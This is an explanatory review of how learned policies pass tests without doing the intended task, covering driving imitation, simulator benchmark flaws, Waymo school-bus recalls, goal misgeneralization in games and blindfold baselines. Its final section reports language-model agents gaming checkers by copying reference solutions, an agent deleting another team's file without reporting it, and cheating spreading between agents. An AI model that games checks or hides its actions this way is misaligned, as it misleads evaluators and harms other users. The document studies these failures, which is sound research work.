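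In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. When the two drove, however, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The standard deviations of the collision counts were nearly as large as the averages. The better predictor may have driven worse because its own past actions misled it, but the experiment does not establish this.

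In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the copycat problem, which they consider the most frequent form of causal confusion. It arises when a policy receives earlier camera images as well as the current one. The earlier images are useful because a single image does not show how fast other cars are moving, but they also reveal what the driver was doing a moment ago.

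Suppose the recording shows a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. If the last two images are the same, the car was standing still, so the driver was braking. Drivers rarely change their action from one moment to the next, so the network can predict that the driver will keep braking. This is wrong only at the moment the car sets off, so in a recording with 200 moments the network would get 199 right, or 99.5%. When the network itself drives and stops at the light, its last two images are the same, so it keeps braking and never sets off.

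Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in six simulated robots that had learned by imitation from pairs of consecutive observations. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six cases, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts', with nearly 40 times less error for a humanoid and about three times less for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Imitators with especially predictable actions tended to earn less reward, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move.

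The correlation alone does not prove that copying caused the poor performance, because a robot that gets stuck for any other reason will also repeat itself. Wen and colleagues provided better evidence by changing the training so that the network had to discard any information about the previous action that did not help predict the next one. Its performance improved significantly on a variety of tasks.

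In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe how an expert driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian, while a copycat policy tends to repeat its last action and brake late or not at all. They train the part of the network that receives past images to predict only the change from the last action to the next, so repeating the last action no longer helps it. They report that this worked better than earlier remedies in CARLA, a driving simulator.

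### Planning without cameras

A planner can use the car's own motion as a shortcut even without past images. Two groups demonstrated this in 2023 on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. A planner predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and the usual measure of error is the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions. Leading planners such as UniAD and VAD use cameras to find other road users and road edges before they plan.

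*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tests a driving network that uses no camera images. The network receives 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the past four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its three layers work out at about 280,000 parameters. The average error of its planned paths was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. Its paths hit other objects in 0.19% of samples, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy that could not drive on real roads.

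In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues objected to the use of past positions, since those came from the human driver and not from the policy. They built a similar network without them, called Ego-MLP. "Ego" refers to the car that the policy controls, and its speed, acceleration and rate of turning are its ego status. They also measured how often a planned path hit the edge of the road, which the standard scores had ignored:

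| Planner | Average error (m) | Hits an object (%) | Hits the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD with ego status in its planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD with ego status in its planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| The same VAD, given blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

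Ego-MLP does about as well as the camera-based planners on the two standard measures. VAD loses much more accuracy without the car's speed and acceleration than without camera images. With blank images, it no longer detects any objects, but its average error rises by only 9 centimetres.

The dataset made this possible because 73.9% of it is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually good enough. The recorded motion also contains information about the scene. If the human driver saw a pedestrian and began to brake, the car's deceleration is already among the inputs, so a planner can continue braking without having detected the pedestrian. In an open-loop test, the next sample starts from where the human drove, so the planner's errors never accumulate. The command given to the planner also contains information about where the human drove next, because Zhai and colleagues followed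 common practice and calculated it from the human's path over the next three seconds.

The cameras did help. Without images, VAD's planned paths hit objects and road edges more often, and UniAD stayed on the road better than Ego-MLP. The average error hardly reflected these differences because difficult moments made up so little of the data.

Li, Yu and colleagues also fed VAD false speeds. When given half the true speed, its average error rose to 3.19 metres, and when given a speed of 100 metres per second, it planned absurd paths. They consider this sensitivity dangerous, but large errors are not surprising here, because any planner has to use the car's speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds. The blank-image test is stronger evidence, since a planner that used its cameras properly should have done far worse without them.

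### Help from the test's own controller

Closed-loop tests address much of this, because a car that drifts out of its lane has to steer back. Most such academic tests use CARLA, and the early ones were easy to exploit. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that the first public CARLA leaderboard did not penalise slow driving, that pedestrians did not matter at such low speeds, and that a car could ignore stop signs.

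A subtler shortcut comes from the navigation system, which gives many policies a target point, the coordinates of a place further along the route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that nearly all the leading CARLA policies returned to their route after drifting because of a strong tendency to steer toward this point. They also found that when a policy is uncertain whether to continue or stop, it may predict the average of the two paths, which slows the car. Both biases raised scores, so apparent progress in understanding traffic may have come partly from them.

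Bench2Drive is now the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for such policies, but its test software could itself steer the car. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues examined the benchmark's code in October 2026 (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026). Bench2Drive has 220 short routes, each with one difficult situation. Besides a success rate, it reports a driving score from 0 to 100, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

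Most policies tested on Bench2Drive predict a path, and a separate controller turns the path into steering. The benchmark's default controller calculates one steering angle from the policy's path and another that points the car at the route's target point. It uses the second angle when that angle is smaller or when the car has strayed far from its path. This rule was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios the controller replaced the policy's steering in more than half of all frames. It could correct a policy's drift but also prevent a policy from swerving around an obstacle.

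Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed this override and ran UniAD and VAD again on a standard subset of ten routes. They also tested a baseline that used no sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered toward the target point. These are the driving scores, with success rates in brackets:

| Policy | Default controller | Policy's own steering | Own steering and corrected target points |
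|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 (30%) | 19.76 (0%) | 26.06 (10%) |
| VAD | 52.37 (30%) | 52.49 (30%) | 59.32 (30%) |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 (20%) | | |

UniAD and VAD had the same success rate and almost the same driving score, but only UniAD depended on the controller to prevent failures.

The last column shows the results after a second fault was corrected. The target point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car during training, but about 65 metres ahead in UniAD's test, where it was behind the car in 13.7% of frames. Some of UniAD's poor steering was therefore a response to inputs unlike any in its training. Correcting the distance helped both policies, but UniAD still reached only half its original score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD perceives traffic and predicts its movements well, but that its planning component makes little use of this information.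 That would also fit the nuScenes findings.

Ten routes are too few to show how much the override mattered overall, since a 30% success rate means three routes. On all 220 routes, UniAD scores 37.58 with both corrections, while *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) lists a published score of 45.8 with the default set-up. That is a much smaller drop than on the ten routes. The finding also does not extend to every policy on the leaderboard, because only two of the eight that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues studied, UniAD and VAD, use the default controller.

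VAD's steady score does not prove that it drives well, either. The sensorless baseline scores within four points of VAD under the default set-up, so a policy can earn most of VAD's score on these ten routes by following the navigation system and ignoring the traffic.

### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive also gives each policy a comfort score, which is the share of one-second segments in a drive where acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving. A stationary car meets every limit, so getting stuck can raise the score.

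Programming errors made this worse. The software compared angles in degrees with limits in radians, which inflated the angles by a factor of about 57, and it assumed ten readings per second although CARLA records twenty. As a result, segments in which a car was moving almost always failed. Across the eight policies, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time standing still. UniAD and VAD stood still nearly half the time and had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores.

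Correcting the programming errors reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stationary car still earned points. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length, so that a car had to move to score. The correlation fell to 0.06. Orion, a policy built around a language model, rose from seventh place to first, and VAD fell from first to fifth.

Comfort also had a correlation of −0.73 with the old driving score, which suggested that policies have to drive harshly to handle difficult situations well. With the new score and an adjustment for speed, the correlation disappeared, although eight policies are too few to rule out a weak one.

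### The same road with one thing changed

The Bench2Drive problems lie mostly in the test, but Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the policies themselves. They point out that CARLA policies usually train on the same kinds of scenario used to test them, so a success may reflect memory. Their benchmark, Fail2Drive, appeared in April 2026 and consists of 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic, but one presents a familiar situation and the other adds a change absent from the standard scenarios. The routes are short, averaging 219 metres, which makes it easier to trace a failure to a single cause.

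They tested seven learned policies, running each three times, along with a rule-based driver that they had written as a check. These are the success rates:

| Policy | Familiar routes (%) | Changed routes (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
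| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

On average, the seven learned policies succeed 22.8% less often on changed routes than on familiar ones, a drop of about 15 percentage points. The strong policies still do better than the weak ones, but the exact ranking changes. PlanT 2.0 leads TransFuser++ by 6.5 points on familiar routes but trails it by 3.1 points on changed ones.

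The rule-based driver shows that nearly all the changed routes can be completed. But it gets object positions directly from the simulator, and its developers extended it specifically for these scenarios, so its success does not show that a policy could recognise every new situation from camera images.

PlanT 2.0 also receives exact object positions, so perception errors don't explain its failures. In one familiar scenario, a construction site blocks the lane and the car has to go around it. PlanT 2.0 got a perfect 100 on a metric that combines driving score and success rate. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it got 0. It had just changed lanes on the same road, so it was capable of the maneuver, but without the cones it did not begin one.

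In the opposite test, a small mailbox stood on the centre line, where a cone might stand, but did not block the car's path. PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if it had reached a construction site. Together, the two tests are good evidence that small objects in that position set off the manoeuvre, rather than a blocked lane. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and a laser scanner, relied on the site's warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. Without it, the score of SimLingo, which has one camera and a language model, fell only from 76 to 56.

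In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed. All these policies can brake, but their training only included obstacles that a car could drive around, so they never learned to wait in front of one.

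An even harder version puts a wall across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road on it. The driving scores of the four strongest learned policies all fell from about 100 to 0. The photograph may explain why a policy with only cameras fails, but it doesn't explain the failure of TransFuser++, because the wall appears in its laser data.

In another scenario, a few pedestrians walk along the lane in front of the car. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit them in 87% of cases. It slowed down, but ran into the pedestrians when they paused. SimLingo can also describe its actions in words, and it often reported following a car or cyclist that did not exist. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute these false descriptions to the language used in its training. SimLingo probably had not learned how to respond to people walking ahead in the lane, so it responded as it would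 in the closest situation it had learned.

Some of what the policies had learned did carry over. In scenarios where they had to slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, the combined scores of the four strongest policies fell by only 7.2% on average. The policies were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, perhaps because deer and zebras have long legs and stand upright. Obscuring parts of a stop sign had no effect on three of the four policies. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as a violation.

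A car can also succeed despite misperceiving the scene. When a parked car stood at an unusual angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often perceived it at the angle standard in CARLA. They sometimes drove around it safely anyway, and their score did not reflect the perception error.

*PlanT 2.0* attributes such shortcuts to the training data. CARLA's standard scenarios contain few kinds of obstacle, and the automated expert that provides the demonstrations always responds to them in much the same way. A policy can then match the expert by learning which objects require a lane change, without learning to check whether the lane is clear. Fail2Drive's results come from a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that they apply to real roads.

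### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Real fleets could also combine a good average with a repeated failure in a rare situation. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, said in December 2025 that its cars had about 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). In the same statement, Waymo announced a recall because its cars had repeatedly failed to stop properly for school buses. The injury-crash comparison is the company's own, and it depends on how well the human drivers' roads and conditions match Waymo's.

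The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had begun to investigate in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, when a Waymo without a safety driver came upon a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, as NHTSA's Tanya Topka noted in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Waymo declined and said its software fixes were sufficient, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

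Waymo gave its explanation in the recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software was designed to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

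A crash rate could not have revealed this. None of the incidents was a crash, and they were rare compared with the distance driven. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which makes roughly 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the true rate was probably higher. To judge how the cars behave around school buses, one would need to know how many stopped buses they met, and neither the filing nor NHTSA's notice gives that number. The timing matters as well. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release, so that record belonged to software that, by Waymo's account, did not yet have the fault. (Establishing a low crash rate for each new version would take a great many miles.)

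Waymo's fleet resembles the simulated cases in one respect, since its average performance revealed little about a particular rare situation. But the cause seems to be different. PlanT 2.0 relied on cones because they were a reliable cue in its training data. If Waymo's account is correct, its cars detected the bus and stopped for it, but a faulty prediction then led one intended behaviour to override another. That would be a conflict between goals rather than a shortcut in the sense used here. The Atlanta incident fits this account, because the car stopped before driving on. But a car that could not determine whether the lights were still flashing might have done the same, and outsiders cannot inspect the software to check which explanation is right.

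An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows why inferring the cause from the behaviour would be unreliable. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then queried a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five cars with human drivers. From the roadside, the Waymo's behaviour would look the same as the fault in the recall filing. But this error arose in the combined system of car and assistant, so a test of the driving software alone might have missed it.

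Incidents continued after the software update. Another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Reuters in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

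The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the update has been much longer. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Unless the update failed to remove the fault Waymo described, the later incidents show that something else can also cause its cars to pass a bus. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

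At the end of November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over two other problems (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. In both situations, as with a school bus, a temporary signal overrides what would normally be correct driving. A tester could repeat ordinary scenes with and without such signals, as Fail2Drive does with its paired routes, to find out whether the cars have a general weakness with temporary signals or several unrelated faults.

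## What do agents in games and software tasks learn while passing?

Computer games let researchers recreate the two-cup problem in thousands of versions and choose which cues go together. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used games to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

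### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns a reward. In the training levels, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably across 100,000 levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising sequences of moves.

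They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent never earned anything just for reaching the end. But "get the coin" and "go right" had brought the same reward in every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

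The coin may still have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and the trained agent missed it less often. But the agent was not necessarily looking for coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, discusses a small advantage in its own standard agent and suggests that it may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

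When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and larger shares increased this further.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze game, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. A mouse that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to cheese a few squares away, whereas going right fails outright when the coin is in the middle of a level. LIBERO's starting regions, a few centimetres wide, are more like the maze case.

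### Too many keys

In CoinRun, the agent's shortcut matched the reward perfectly during training, but in another of Langosco and colleagues' games the match was only approximate. In that game, the agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key.

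The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game and calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent that values keys for their own sake would do noticeably worse there than one that only wants to open chests. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two agents would do about equally well, so success there doesn't show which goal an agent has learned.

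### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of this failure that nobody set up deliberately. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. During training, a second character, the expert, often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it.

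At test time, an "anti-expert" replaced the expert and visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles just as skilfully, lost reward at one sphere after another, and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. The agent's inputs included the reward it had just received, so it could have detected the mistake.

Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down. This time the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure of skill did less harm, because an agent that stays stuck scores about zero.

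The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce failures of skill. But if the reward estimate is wrong, a better world model could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

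### Is it really a goal?

Shah and colleagues count an agent as having a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing a task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. This definition avoids part of the objection that "go right" is a habit and that calling it a goal credits the agent with more than its behaviour supports. Goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they test by asking whether a little extra training would let it do the task well.

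Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal criterion. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that it pursues some reward *R*, and the other is that it is a "device" *d* that follows a fixed rule from observation to action:

*P*agent(τ) = Σ *P*(τ | *R*) · *w*(*R*)

*P*device(τ) = Σ *P*(τ | *d*) · *w*(*d*)

Here *w* is the weight given in advance to each candidate reward or rule. A policy counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger on average. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random.

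The result depends on which devices are allowed. Langosco and colleagues used devices that could detect only the type of square directly ahead, so none could follow the rule "head for this spot". A richer set of devices might explain the same paths equally well. The researchers acknowledge that candidate goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

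They also made the wall passable to test whether the CoinRun agent had learned to go to the wall or simply to go right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests it had learned to go right. But training also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it awkward to attribute a single goal to the agent.

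The word "goal" suggests that an agent would find another way to its target if the usual way were blocked, and the mazes test this much better than CoinRun does. To reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, the mouse often has to turn left or down, so moving in one fixed direction won't get it there. The CoinRun agent, however, might only have learned to press right and jump over things.

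An agent's behaviour can also fall between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a game with monsters, where shields give protection but earn no reward. It trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, though less readily than if it had valued shields for their own sake. Assuming that it did value them that way would poorly predict how many apples it collects.

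*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* further proposes that policies can have internally represented goals, which may be implicit in what a network has learned. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a policy has such goals, though researchers have looked for these representations inside game-playing networks. The behavioural sense is enough for most purposes here. Researchers designed many of the known examples to display the problem, as Shah and colleagues say of their own, so it is hard to tell how common it is.

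### Answering without looking

Researchers can avoid the question of an agent's goals by removing one of its inputs and checking whether it still succeeds. The LIBERO and nuScenes tests did this with blank instructions and blank images, and researchers have used the method since at least 2018.

In Embodied Question Answering (EQA), an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?" and is supposed to find the car before answering. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tests programs that never see the house. The simplest always gives the most common answer and is right 17.15% of the time. Another finds the same question, or the most similar one, in the training data and gives its most frequent answer, which is right 48.45% of the time. The best agent that explored the house scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object and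 44.32% when it started 50 steps away.

The dataset made this easy because all but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, and many questions had one answer that was much more common than the others. A slightly more elaborate blindfolded program answered 53% of colour questions correctly but only 9% of questions about what was on or next to something, which were rare in training and had more varied answers.

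*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) responds by reporting navigation alongside answers. The blindfolded program gave the best answers of the methods compared, but its navigation was no better than random. Other methods navigated far better, which makes their answers more credible, according to the paper. But good navigation is only limited support for an answer, because an agent can walk up to the car and still answer from habit.

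Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, removed vision and language in turn from models for three datasets. In Room-to-Room, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. IQUAD asks questions about simulated rooms, such as how many of some object there are. For both question-answering tasks, they supplied the necessary views, so that only the answering was tested. These are the success rates in unfamiliar homes or rooms, in per cent:

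| Task | Full model | No vision | No language | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room, trained on correct routes only | 19.6 | 22.1 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Room-to-Room, trained on its own routes | 21.8 | 13.9 | 13.3 | 16.3 |
| EQA answers | 64.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| IQUAD answers | 88.3 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 41.7 |

In the first row, the model did better without vision than with it. Even a model that received only its own previous action and a list of available moves scored 17.1%, slightly more than the baseline, which walks in a random direction. Routes in the data follow patterns, such as rarely turning left immediately after turning right, and a model can learn these without vision.

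In the second row, the model chose its own moves during training and learned how to get back on course. It then did clearly better with both inputs than with either alone. So the first result came partly from the training method, and a good score without vision does not prove that vision is useless for the task.

IQUAD shows how a dataset can prevent the problem. Its developers generated the rooms at random, so the question alone gives little information about the answer, and models given only one input barely beat the baseline. ManipScope applies a similar idea to robots by repeating one starting scene with several instructions. LIBERO, published five years after the blindfold results, had a similar weakness, which researchers found in much the same way. Thomason and colleagues had recommended testing every new model separately without vision and without language, since many papers removed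 only one of them.

### Passing without doing the task

Language-model agents that write software or operate computers are not embodied, but they are a useful comparison because researchers have examined their successes in unusual detail. These agents read a task, run commands and edit files, and then a program called a checker tests whether they passed.

The typical problem in software tasks is that an agent can cheat and still get full marks. In CoinRun, the agent earned little reward when the coin moved, so the low score was a sign that something was wrong. Shah and colleagues call the software problem specification gaming, where the feedback itself is wrong. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal.

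In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Instructions that explicitly forbade cheating reduced its frequency from 33.0% to 8.5% at best, and some of these instructions increased it in four models.

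Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if it does not reflect a real solution, and count it as a violation only if the record shows how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. Language models made these judgements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs, and the models matched them in all 31 cases where the two agreed.

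On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations involved a reference solution that the test set-up had left accessible. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, violations fell from 24 to 4, so little of the drop between those models comes from tasks leaving the count because the newer model stopped cheating and failed them. The test set-ups were not identical, so some of the differences may not come from the models.

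In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance.

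Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

Agents with similar success rates can differ widely in these tendencies. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the tasks in a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro that blocks known ways of cheating, and that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%. In Gray Swan's scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Claude Opus 5, according to Faisal, in 14.1%.

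A cheating rate, like a success rate, is an average that can hide differences between conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Luo and colleagues compared, but on 13% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. Agents also cheated more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted in Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not.

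Most of these figures probably miss some cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can overlook cheating. All five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

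### Checkers that accept wrong work

An agent can also pass with wrong work without intending to cheat. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (about 20%) failed the stricter ones. The original tests came from real software projects, whose programmers had written them to check one particular fix rather than catch every wrong one.

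*Veritas* (2026) audits checkers by feeding them deliberately wrong results. In Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, 27 of 82 checkers accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One accepted a medical analysis in which random numbers had replaced the patients' survival times. In τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the checkers for 33 of 146 tasks accepted an agent that nearly got the task right, though they rejected one that did nothing. For 24 more tasks, the checker's database comparison passed even the agent that did nothing. Defects of this kind were less common in newer sets, affecting 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

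Checkers also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failures it audited across five benchmarks were wrong verdicts, either because the checker missed a valid solution or the task was broken. In one example, the checker failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book.

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, repaired 391 and discarded 89. By their categories, 403 of these 480 tasks had faults that can make correct solutions fail, such as tests for behaviour not mentioned in the instructions. Another 56 could be passed too easily because they gave away part of the answer or had tests that were too weak. Many of the repairs changed only the grading files, so the 403 figure does not mean that all those tasks regularly gave the wrong result. Before the repairs were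 complete, one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it passed. When its access to those solutions was blocked, it passed only 237 of the 351.

### Lessons for robot tests

The audits suggest an easy precaution for robot evaluations. Before testing anything else, researchers can run the success check on a policy that does nothing and on a few scripted wrong outcomes. On physical robots, where a person often judges success, they can show the judges recordings of near misses instead.

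Removing inputs carries over directly to robots, and Jiang and colleagues' policy without a language encoder is a modern version of the blindfolded program. The lesson about varied training also applies, but it takes more work. A game can generate 2,000 levels with a moved coin with almost no effort, while someone may have to demonstrate each new layout on a real arm. The variation also has to break the link that the policy relies on, which may be why Fei and colleagues' extra training helped with some changes much more than others.

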